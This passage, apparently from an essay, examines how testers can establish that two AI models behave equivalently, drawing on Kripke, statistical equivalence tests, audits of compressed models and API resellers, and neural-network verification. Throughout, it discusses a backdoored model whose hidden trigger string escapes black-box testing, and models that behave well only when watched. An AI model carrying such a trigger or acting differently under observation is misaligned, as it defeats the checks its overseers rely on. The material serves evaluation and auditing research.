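|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (15 digits) | Plain | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (15 digits) | Helped | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Lucie-7B (30 digits) | Plain | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B (30 digits) | Helped | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The two versions of Lucie-7B differ by half a point on sums of the length they trained on, so someone who tested only those sums would probably call them equivalent. On sums with one or two more digits, they differ by 20 points. All four versions loosely resemble a person who computes quus, with the training length in place of 57, though some of them still get a few of the longer sums right.

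Barman and colleagues found a similar gap in word problems. They paired each of 214 school-level math problems with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the variants when asked directly, a difference of three problems. Each model then had to write a formula for the original problem and apply that formula to the variant. Qwen3-32B got 86.9% right this way and Qwen3-8B got 72.0%, a difference of 32 problems.

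Correct answers can also hide how a model reached them. Researchers gave Qwen3-32B a digit-by-digit procedure for addition and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90.

These results are good evidence that models with similar scores can differ on nearby inputs, but they are not evidence for the Kripkean thesis itself, which would stand even if every model had added thirty-digit numbers perfectly. The researchers found all of these differences by running more tests. They recommend testing whether models can form abstract rules and apply them repeatedly, but such tests also produce a finite set of results, the same limitation they criticize in earlier work. They acknowledge that their experiments are narrow. Longer sums test whether a model can represent long numbers as well as add them, and the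 models may have seen the original word problems in training.

### Familiar categories

Goodman's answer to his own puzzle was that people should prefer categories with a long record of use in predictions, which he called entrenched. "Green" has such a record and "grue" doesn't, so it is right to predict that the next emerald will be green. By the same standard, a tester may predict that the new model will go on responding as M does, and ignore the possibility of a string on which the two would differ.

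Entrenchment makes the prediction reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it is true. Goodman himself wrote that a valid induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Entrenchment reflects how people have talked in the past, and someone who wants to hide a difference in a model can ignore it.

A worse problem for judging character is that some of the most worrying hypotheses use familiar categories. People have long said of employees and schoolchildren that they behave well when someone is watching, and "refuses if asked bluntly" is just as ordinary. A model that fits one of these descriptions could pass the same tests as a model that behaves well everywhere, and Goodman's rule gives no reason to dismiss either hypothesis as grue-like.

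### Dispositions

A natural reply to Kripke is that what people mean by "+" depends on what they would answer, even for sums they have never met. Someone who would answer 125 means plus, and someone who would answer 5 means quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems that Kripke raises for this reply. First, people's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long to take in. Second, people are disposed to make systematic mistakes, and someone who adds incorrectly can still mean plus. Third, meaning is normative, in that meaning plus is supposed to make 125 the answer a person should give, whereas a disposition is only about the answer they would give.

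*A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* examines the first problem. Kripke wrote that "the totality of my dispositions, is finite", so no disposition covers every possible sum. Defenders of the dispositional theory can answer that a person with a longer life and a bigger brain would give the right sum. Kripke responds that nobody knows what someone with extra brain matter would do, and that they might go insane. Insisting that they would carry out their intention to add assumes what the theory was supposed to explain. The *Critique* instead suggests limiting the requirement to numbers that a person could in principle grasp, and adding that addition must be the simplest function that fits their answers.

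The dispositional reply works much better for trained models than for people. A model's weights give it a disposition for every prompt it can receive. The problem about mistakes also disappears, because equivalence concerns what two models would output, whether or not the outputs are correct. The problem partly returns when evaluators ask about a model's character, since they must decide whether one harmful response in 10,000 is a slip or part of what the model is like.

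But a model can have a definite disposition without anyone knowing what it is. Barman and colleagues present this as a regress in which the skeptic asks how anyone knows that they have a plus disposition rather than a quus disposition. M and M* have definite but different dispositions, and a tester cannot tell which one is answering from tests that omit the string.

### Simple functions

The *Critique*'s appeal to the simplest function has a counterpart in machine learning. Many researchers think that training favors simple functions, and that this helps explain why very large networks do well on new data instead of memorizing their training data. On this view, ordinary training would almost never produce M*, because nothing in the data would push the weights toward detecting a random string.

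A rough calculation shows how strongly a preference for simplicity counts against a hidden string. One common way to formalize the preference is to halve the initial probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. Describing a random string of 40 letters and digits takes 40 × log₂ 62, or about 238 bits, so any particular M* is less probable than M by a factor of at least 2²³⁸. But the tester has to consider every possible string, and there are also about 2²³⁸ of those, so the two factors cancel. That leaves only the bits needed to describe the mechanism that detects a string and switches the response. If that takes 20 bits, a hidden string somewhere is about a million times less probable than no string, and if it takes ten bits, about a thousand times. Nobody knows the right figure for a neural network, or how closely description length tracks what training favors.

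Barman and colleagues found some evidence that biases of this general kind matter. They trained a version of Qwen3-0.6B with position labels that line up the digits of the two numbers in columns. Accuracy rose from 0% to 34.2% on sums with numbers three or four digits longer than those in training. Since the labels include no instructions for carrying or adding up a column, the researchers conclude that the added bias accounts for most of the improvement.

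The same experiment also counts against relying on simplicity. Addition is a very simple rule, yet without the labels the model got none of those longer sums right. Training may not favor the rules that people find simple. Models with different architectures or training methods can also have different biases, so they can agree on the training data and still give different answers on other inputs.

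The reply fails altogether if someone plants the difference. A developer who wants M* can add training examples that pair the string with the hidden behavior. M then no longer fits the data, and the simplest function that does may well be M*. A tester with only black-box access cannot rule this out, because simplicity is a good guide only when the tester knows how the developer trained the model.

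### Evidence that favors one hypothesis

Agreement on tests can still support equivalence when the results fit both M and M*, because it rules out other alternatives. The strength of that support depends on how probable a hidden string was before testing.

Suppose a tester considers only three possibilities about a new model: it matches M everywhere, it differs on one prompt in a hundred, or it differs only on prompts with a hidden string. Suppose also that responses involve no chance. The tester runs 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, and the models agree on all of them. If they differed on one prompt in a hundred, the probability of this result would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Under each of the other two hypotheses it would be practically 1. The table shows the tester's probabilities before and after applying Bayes' rule, for a supplier the tester trusts and for one the tester suspects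 of planting a difference. The rule multiplies each initial probability by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Trusted, before | Trusted, after | Suspected, before | Suspected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches M everywhere | 50% | 99.8% | 30% | 60% |
| Differs on one prompt in a hundred | 49.9% | 0.004% | 50% | 0.004% |
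| Differs only with a hidden string | 0.1% | 0.2% | 20% | 40% |

With the trusted supplier, testing raises the tester's confidence that the models match from about 50% to near certainty, even though a hidden string would still fit the evidence. With the suspected supplier, the same 1,000 results leave a 40% chance of a hidden difference. In both cases, testing does not change the odds of "matches everywhere" against "hidden string", which stay at 500 to 1 for the trusted supplier and 3 to 2 for the suspected one. A million more prompts without the string would not change them either. Only other evidence could, such as records of how the supplier trained the model or an analysis of what its weights compute, though the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that looking inside a model leaves the same doubt.

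## The case that sampling is enough once a tolerance is stated

Statisticians who defend testing can grant that M* exists and that no finite set of tests excludes it, but they deny that anyone needs to exclude it. The managers of a clinic who replace one chatbot with another want to know how often the two models will differ on the questions patients ask, and whether that is acceptable. They don't care what either model would do with 40 random characters that no patient will ever type. They can estimate how often the models differ from a random sample of patients' questions, and judge whether the result is acceptable if they state beforehand how big a difference they would accept.

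Medicine has worked this way for decades. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recalls that early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept relying on trials but began to require ones large enough to support the claims based on them. Kaur wants AI developers likewise to work out which claims a test of a given size can support, and to make only those.

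### The rule of three

If a tester draws n prompts at random from those that users send, and the old and new models differ on none of them, the tester can be 95% confident that the models differ on fewer than about 3/n of all such prompts (the rule of three). After 300 prompts the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

The rule follows from the chance of missing a difference. If the models differ on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

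Drug-safety staff use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it. If none of 1,500 patients had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. Whatever the true share of differing prompts, the chance that a tester sees no difference and sets the limit too low is at most about 5%. The probability that a particular pair of models falls below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a difference was before testing. This is why the same clean results meant less for the suspected supplier than for the trusted one.

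When answers involve chance, comparing whole responses is usually too strict, so a tester can instead draw one response per prompt from each model and count the harmful ones. If neither model gives a harmful response to any of n prompts, the gap between their rates of harm is below 3/n with 95% confidence, because the gap can't be larger than the higher of the two rates. AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If neither model gave a harmful response on a random sample of that size, the gap would be below about 0.6% with the same confidence.

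A clean result is stronger evidence when the harm would otherwise be more common. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, one with a certain rate of harm and one with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable under the lower rate. Even one harmful response in 520 would favor the lower rate, because a tester should expect about five at a rate of 1%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as probable under the lower rate, which is almost no evidence. Kaur also calculates that for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds of the higher rate, and recommends that evaluators look for another kind of evidence for rates that low.

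### Matching the tests to actual use

The limit of 3/n applies only to the population from which the tester drew the prompts. If 5% of the prompts in use are of a kind the tests left out, such as questions in Portuguese, the models could differ on every one of them. A tester with 3,000 clean results could then conclude only that the models differ on less than about 5.1% of prompts in use. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower that figure, because nearly all of it comes from the prompts that were left out.

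A tester can reduce this problem by sampling from recorded conversations, if users have agreed to it. But the recordings come from people talking to the old model, and people who find that a new model writes better code will probably give it longer and harder jobs than those in the recordings. A developer can deal with this by releasing the new model to a small random group of users first and sampling from their prompts.

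Even when tests match real use perfectly, a small test can miss problems that will show up at scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often receives many orders of magnitude more queries than its testers ran. On a service that handles 10 million prompts a day, a limit of 0.1% on differing responses allows up to 10,000 of them daily. The paper proposes using a small sample to forecast how likely a failure is in a much larger one, for example whether any of 10,000 attempts to break a model's safeguards will succeed when 100 attempts of the same kind have failed.

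The rule also requires independent random draws, and AI developers often report something else. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that several developers had published. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted challenges and scored each over 30 attempts, while a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the formula. A hundred failed attempts at one task are good evidence about that task but weak evidence about the next. A "0%" reported without a total is even harder to use, because it might mean none out of 20 or a small number rounded down.

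### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Two models rarely agree on every test item, so testers need a method that allows for some differences. Many check whether the gap between the models' scores is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would often produce. If it isn't, they are tempted to call the models equivalent.

Suppose an old model gets 80 of 100 questions right and its successor gets 74. Only the old model was right on 13 questions, and only the new one was right on 7. A standard test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.26, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the gap isn't statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 15. The test was too small to detect a serious decline, and a test with 30 questions would have been even less likely to find a significant difference.

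Large tests have the opposite problem, because they can make an effect far too small to matter statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen. If developers only had to show that a test found no significant difference, they would have an incentive to test as little as possible.

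The two one-sided tests procedure, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing drugs, avoids both problems. The tester chooses a margin m and starts by assuming that the models differ by at least that much. The tester then uses one test to try to rule out that the new model is worse by m or more, and another to try to rule out that it is better by m or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can claim that the models differ by less than m. Running two tests doesn't double the risk of a false claim, because the new model can't be both m worse and m better. If it is m worse, the tester makes the false claim only when the first test is in error, which happens at most 5% of the time.

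A simpler way to carry out the same procedure is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. In the example above, that interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 13, so with a margin of 2 points the successor fails the test, even though the difference wasn't significant.

### Who chooses the margin, and when

Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten models' responses to 62 questions by how closely they followed an expert's reference answer. Eight of the models scored almost the same. All 28 pairs among those eight were equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, but only 24 were with a margin of 3. The pairs that failed involved models at the extremes of the group, such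 as Llama, with 77.6% deviation from the expert's answer, and DeepSeek, with 80.5%.

A tester who picks the margin after seeing the data can always find one that the models pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would pass, but describes these margins as limits on how large an effect could be, not as findings of equivalence. In one comparison with 33 items, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations but the smallest passing margin was 0.427, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

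*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also reports the tightest margin its data support, and presents this as an advantage because the researchers don't choose the margin. Both papers are right about their own purposes. A reported limit is useful because readers can compare it with whatever difference they care about. But calling two models equivalent means claiming that the remaining difference doesn't matter, and statistics can't establish that. The clinic's managers have to decide how many wrong answers about drug doses they will accept, and they should decide before they know which number suits them.

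### How many questions a test needs

Amogh Singh gives a formula for the number of questions in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, an August 2026 audit of claims about compressed models. Both models answer the same questions, and on each one the new model gains a point, loses a point or stays level with the old one. If neither model is better overall, the variance of this change is the churn d, the share of questions on which exactly one of the two is right. For a margin m, the formula is

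n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

The 1.645 makes each one-sided test a 5% test, and the 0.842 gives each an 80% chance of passing when the models are equally accurate. Their sum is 2.487. With a churn of 0.12 and a margin of 2 points, √d is 0.3464, and 2.487 × 0.3464 / 0.02 is about 43.07. Squaring that gives about 1,855 questions.

That figure is too low for the 80% power that Singh wants. Equally accurate models have to pass both tests, and with 1,855 questions they do so only about 60% of the time, because the observed gap can stray too far in either direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing both and raises the number of questions to about 2,570. The number also rises quickly if the models aren't equally accurate. With a true gap of 1 point and a margin of 2, the tester needs about 7,400 questions.

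| Benchmark | Typical churn | Questions by Singh's formula, margin of 2 points | For an 80% chance of passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| All benchmarks together | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

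GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because compressed models changed fewer of their answers on it. Testing both models on the same questions also takes far fewer questions than testing them on separate samples, which would take about 7,700 for all benchmarks together by the same formula. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples every number in the table.

### An audit of compressed models

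Singh took the churn figures from 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, using published results for individual questions. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median accuracy gap of 2.2 points. Most of the changes cancelled out because some questions went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

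In 145 of the comparisons the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The most extreme case was a 198-question test on which the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong, so the models differed on a third of the questions. Singh points out that such exact cancellation is more likely to happen by chance on a short test.

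Most of the comparisons were too small either to establish equivalence within 2 points or to detect a difference. This was true of 69% of the comparisons in one group, which consisted mainly of compressed versions of 2023 models that volunteers had submitted to a public leaderboard. It was true of 78% in a group of newer compressed models from a single vendor, even though these models had changed much less. Neither group is a random sample of compressed models, and Singh doesn't claim that the percentages apply to compression in general.

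The audit also collected published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Of the 16 that met its criteria, none had a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave numbers measured afterwards. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks it covered, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. Five gave too little information to assess. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and by the audit's formula, ten of the other eleven were based on enough questions for a margin of 2 points.

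Differences between two similar models can also come from details that few reports mention. In a controlled experiment, Singh compressed four models with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested them on two benchmarks. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Changing only that sample reversed which method scored better in five of the eight comparisons. In one of them, the two methods were 0.58 points apart on average but differed on 17.7% of questions. In another check, changing how the software extracted the final answer from the same responses raised a model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

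These findings concern how developers report tests, and a developer could fix most of the problems with a few extra lines in each report. But they also show that a margin on accuracy limits only the difference in accuracy. Two models can pass with a 2-point margin while giving different answers to 12% of questions. A customer whose product depends on particular answers may need a margin on this churn instead, along with a measurement of how often the old model's own answers change between runs, because some churn is ordinary randomness.

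### Testing whether two models give the same responses

Accuracy tests need questions with right answers, and many of the things people ask a chatbot have none. Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the responses themselves. They wanted to check companies that sell access to open models through an API, which lets other software send prompts to a model on the company's servers, because some of them compress or otherwise alter the model without telling anyone.

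For each prompt, the user draws several responses from the API and several from a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two responses to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is the average similarity within the trusted set, plus the average within the API's set, minus twice the average between the two sets. If responses match at 30 positions within each set but at only 24 between them, the statistic is 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. Identical models should give about zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the user shuffles the responses between the sets many times and recomputes the statistic each time. This is a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution.

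With about ten responses per prompt, the test detected altered versions of a model about 77% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services running four Llama models and found that 11 of the services differed from the versions Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test was much weaker at detecting mild compression that stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Its similarity measure can also miss some differences no matter how many responses the user draws.

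One of the experiments supports the sampling view more directly. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on 1,000 coding examples, then asked the original and the new version to continue Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. Ordinary training seems to affect a model's responses broadly, so a random sample has a good chance of catching a change that nobody tried to hide.

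Later audits needed fewer queries and were harder for a dishonest provider to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) draws only one response per prompt from the API and many from the trusted copy, then ranks the API's response among them. If the API is running the same model as the trusted copy, every rank is equally likely. The method outperformed the earlier test with the same number of queries. Sending each prompt once also looks more like ordinary traffic than sending it ten times, so a provider is less likely to spot the audit and switch to the right model for it.

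A provider may also switch models for only some customers or requests. *KBF* (2026), an audit of companies that resell access to other companies' models, notes that the chance of detecting this depends on the share of requests that go to the substitute. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job and compares which one it picks. The paper expects this choice to stay the same even if the provider changes its standing instructions in a way that alters the wording of every response.

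These tests all start by assuming that the two models are the same, so they are much better at refuting equivalence than at establishing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers, warns that finding no difference doesn't prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Such a result has the same weakness as a finding of "no significant difference" in accuracy.

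An exact match is also the wrong standard for a service that may legitimately use different chips or software. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead defines a range of acceptable configurations and flags an API only if too many of its responses are improbable under all of them. This range is close to a declared tolerance. An auditor could go further and limit the distance between the two models, using Gao and colleagues' method to estimate it. They found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so distances between familiar models give some idea of what tolerance would be reasonable.

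### Searching for differences nobody expected

The methods so far measure something the tester chose in advance, whether accuracy, harm or similarity of wording, and none describes how two models differ in character. Kaplan's questions do, but only for the dispositions Kaplan thought to ask about.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated the search for differences between two models. They group prompts by topic and collect both models' responses to each prompt. For every topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ, for example that one is more cautious. Another language model then scores new responses by how well they fit the hypothesis, without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers keep the hypothesis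 if the scores separate the two models better than chance. They also correct for testing many hypotheses, so that on average no more than about 5% of those they keep should be false.

To check the method, they secretly instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with an uninstructed copy. The search identified the persona in every run, even though it used only prompts about other personas. It succeeded on about 65% of the topics. They then tested real changes by comparing a Llama model with a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and confirmed differences on about 108 of 135 topics. For a model in which researchers had edited particular facts, they confirmed differences on about 41.

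This method partly answers the complaint that tests find only what testers look for, since nobody has to name a trait beforehand, but somebody still has to choose the prompts. When a change didn't show up in the responses to those prompts, the method reported no differences, which is correct for those prompts but gives no information about others. A kept hypothesis is good evidence that the models differ, but an empty list doesn't limit how large the remaining differences could be, so it needs to be paired with a limit like the one the rule of three provides.

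### Averages and worst cases

Defenders of sampling concede that their guarantee covers the average over a population of prompts, not the worst prompt in it. Two models that show no difference on 3,000 random prompts could still differ on every message from people in a mental health crisis, if those messages made up less than 0.1% of the traffic.

To catch such cases, a tester can sample each important situation separately. If two models show no differences on about 300 prompts sampled from one category, the tester can be 95% confident that they differ on less than 1% of prompts in that category. To have 95% confidence in that limit for 50 categories at once, the tester needs about 690 prompts in each, or 34,500 in total. That is practical, and for most purposes it is a much better test than 34,500 prompts drawn from all traffic. But it covers only the categories that someone listed, and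 it limits only the average rate of differences within each.

Small differences can also build up from one model to the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that its limits don't constrain effects that accumulate when a system repeatedly processes its own output. Similarly, a limit on the change in each update doesn't hold the total change over several updates to that same limit. If each of five updates loses just under 2 points of accuracy, every new model can pass as equivalent to the one before it, while the last is almost 10 points worse than the first. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each new model with the original, but customers can make that comparison only until the developer retires the original.

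Sampling gives M* the same verdict as M, and that verdict is right for the clinic as long as no one knows the string. Once someone does, the relevant prompts are the ones that person chooses to send, and a sample of patients' questions doesn't represent them. Limits for rare triggers also depend on how an attacker picks the prompts. The clinic's managers can rely on a sample to learn how the new model will treat ordinary patients, but they need other evidence about how it will treat someone who knows the string.

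## The case that known structure makes equivalence provable

M* can respond to its string only because some part of it recognizes the string. Anyone who knows that a machine has no room for such a part can rule out M* without guessing the string. *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (Moore, 1956) proves that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results. But it also proves that if two machines have at most n internal states each and behave differently, some string of at most 2n − 1 inputs will expose the difference.

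### Machines with few states

A machine of this kind takes one input symbol at a time. A fixed table gives its output and next state for each combination of current state and symbol.

Consider two burglar alarms, each with two states, quiet and ringing. Every second, each alarm receives a 1 if the door is open and a 0 if it is closed. It outputs 1 if it was ringing just before that input arrived and 0 if it was quiet. Both alarms start quiet and begin ringing when they receive a 1. Alarm A then rings forever, but alarm B goes quiet at the next 0.

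| Input | Alarm A outputs | Alarm B outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 000 | 000 |
| 010 | 001 | 001 |
| 011 | 001 | 001 |
| 100 | 011 | 010 |
| 101 | 011 | 010 |
| 110 | 011 | 011 |
| 111 | 011 | 011 |

The alarms agree on every string of one or two symbols, so a tester who stopped there would have called them identical. But testing every string of up to three symbols is enough to settle whether these alarms, or any other pair of two-state machines, behave identically. The proof starts by grouping the four states of the two machines by how they respond to a single symbol. If all four respond alike, the machines can never differ. Otherwise there are at least two groups.

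The states can then be sorted again by how they respond to two-symbol strings. If no group splits, longer strings won't split any, because every state leads only to states that the sorting has already compared. If a group does split, there are at least three groups, and another split at three symbols makes four. Four states can't form more than four groups, so any two states that differ at all differ within three symbols. Every shorter string is the start of one of the eight in the table, so those eight are enough to decide equivalence.

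These tests work because the tester knows how many states the machines have. A machine that responds to a particular string of 40 characters must keep track of how much of the string it has received, which takes at least 40 states, so a two-state alarm cannot have such a trigger. The tester has to learn the number of states from something like a circuit diagram, because Moore also showed that no finite experiment can reveal it.

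In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow found smaller sets of tests that work when the tester knows one machine's full table and the maximum number of states in the other. Each extra state the maximum allows multiplies the number of tests by the number of input symbols. With 62 letters and digits and 40 extra states, the multiplier is 62⁴⁰, the same as the number of strings in the skeptics' argument.

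A language model has a state for every possible prompt. Even if prompts are limited to 1,000 tokens, that is about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, so Moore's bound requires strings of about 2 × 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ tokens, and running every possible prompt once would be quicker. Many of these states may lead to the same behavior, which would make the relevant number smaller, but nobody knows how to count the distinct ones. Knowing that a successor has as many weights as its predecessor doesn't help much either, since training can build a detector out of units the model already has.

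### Functions that change slowly

Like a limit on the number of states, a limit on how fast a function can change lets a finite set of tests support a conclusion about all inputs. Suppose two networks each take two numbers between 0 and 1 and return one number, and neither output can change by more than L per unit of distance between inputs. The distance between two inputs is the larger of the differences between their first numbers and between their second numbers.

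We can divide the square of possible inputs into 100 × 100 small squares with sides of 0.01 and test both networks at the center of each. Every possible input is within 0.005 of a tested point. Between that point and the input, each network's output changes by at most 0.005L, so the gap between the networks changes by at most 0.01L. If L is 2 and the largest gap in the tests is 0.03, the gap is at most 0.05 everywhere. This takes 10,000 tests and, unlike a random sample, limits the gap at the worst input as well as the average gap.

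But the number of tests multiplies by 100 with each additional input. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a shade of gray between 0 and 1, so the same grid needs 100⁷⁸⁴ = 10¹⁵⁶⁸ tests. Even a grid with two points per pixel needs 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, tests, and it guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.5L above the largest one seen.

The tester also has to know L. Tests can show that L is at least some number, by finding a place where the output changes that fast, but they can't show that it isn't larger. An upper limit has to come from the weights. Multiplying the maximum amplification of each layer gives one, but for a deep network it is usually far too large to be useful.

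The argument doesn't carry over well to language models, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Adding the word "not" to a request can rightly reverse the response, and changing one character of M*'s string switches the model from one behavior to another.

### Proof by cases

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. For neural networks, the proof starts from the weights, so it needs white-box access. Most of the work concerns networks made of ReLU units, the kind that M* uses to detect its string. A ReLU unit is either on, and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or off, and outputs zero. If someone fixes which units are on, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic.

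Here is a proof for two networks with one unit each. The original computes max(0, 0.52x − 0.2). A compressed copy rounds the weight to 0.5 and computes max(0, 0.5x − 0.2). The input x lies between 0 and 1. The original's unit is on when x is above about 0.385, and the copy's is on when x is above 0.4. Each unit can be on or off, so there are four cases.

- If both units are off, both outputs are zero.
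- If only the original's unit is on, x is at most 0.4, and the gap is at most 0.52 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.008.
- If only the copy's unit is on, x has to be both below 0.385 and above 0.4, which is impossible.
- If both units are on, the gap is 0.02x, which is at most 0.02.

The two networks therefore never differ by more than 0.02. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, and nobody had to run either network.

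With more units, each case becomes a set of linear constraints on the inputs, and a computer can quickly find the largest gap they allow. But two networks with 84 units between them have 2⁸⁴ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10²⁵, which is too many to check one by one. Most are impossible, like the third case above, and a good verification tool rules out large groups of them together.

In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) checked equivalence by passing a whole region of inputs through the first network at once. Wherever a unit could be on for some of the inputs and off for others, their tool split the region in two. It then passed each piece through the second network and compared the outputs. This took about 15 hours in total on nine pairs of small networks. Two changes reduced the time for the same nine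 pairs to 26 minutes. The tool first approximated the uncertain units, using a slightly larger set of outputs that was easier to compute, and made exact splits only where the approximation was too loose to decide whether the networks were equivalent. It also used a rule for guessing how many splits it would need.

### Analyzing two networks together

A tool that analyzes each network separately and then compares the results will usually give a bound on their difference that is too loose to be useful. In the one-unit example, the original's output lies between 0 and 0.32 and the copy's between 0 and 0.30. These ranges alone allow the outputs to differ by as much as 0.32, because they don't account for both networks receiving the same x.

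Differential verification tracks the difference between the two networks. Before the units apply their cutoff at zero, the two totals differ by 0.02x, which is at most 0.02. A cutoff at zero cannot push two numbers further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.02. This reaches the same answer as the four cases without considering any of them. *SimCert* (2026), a method for certifying compressed networks, also relies on the fact that when a compressed network's weights are close to the original's, tracking the difference gives much tighter limits than calculating limits for each network separately.

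In 2024, Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, a tool that calculates limits on the gap between two networks layer by layer. They ran it on small networks that control collision avoidance in aircraft and on others that read handwritten digits. In each pair, the second network was a pruned copy of the first, with some of its weights or units removed and often more training afterward. A tool could solve each problem by proving that the two networks stay within a tolerance of each other over some region of inputs, or by finding an input in that region where they don't.

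| Tool | Aircraft: proofs | Aircraft: differences found | Digits: proofs | Digits: differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv (the 2021 tool) | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff proved the most pairs equivalent. On the digit problems, it completed about 15 times as many proofs when it tracked the gap between the two networks as when it didn't. The general-purpose α,β-CROWN was better at finding differences on those problems, probably because it attacks the networks to look for inputs on which they differ.

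Joint analysis works best when the two sets of weights are nearly the same. In the 2021 experiments, an earlier differential tool called ReluDiff quickly verified a network against a copy whose weights differed by about 0.00009 on average. When retraining had changed the weights by about 0.48 on average, the tool was much slower, and it ran out of time with strict tolerances. *MUC-G4* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reusing a proof about an original network to speed up a proof about its compressed copy. The old proof often still applied if the developers had only rounded the weights, but less often if they had removed some.

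The need for matching structure is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to compare a language model with its successor. Each weight in a rounded copy of a model corresponds to a weight in the original. But if a company trains a successor from new random weights, or gives it a different number of layers, no unit in one model corresponds to a particular unit in the other. A tool then can't track small differences between matching units, and has to analyze the two models almost separately.

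Sometimes a proof fails because the networks aren't equivalent. Teuber and colleagues write that top-1 equivalence over a large region is typically impossible to prove for a pruned network, because pruning always changes some answers. They propose a weaker requirement, that the new network give the same answer wherever the old one is at least, say, 90% confident. A formula called softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities, and an answer with a probability of 90% must have a score at least ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than any other. The new network's scores can therefore differ somewhat from the old one's without changing the answer.

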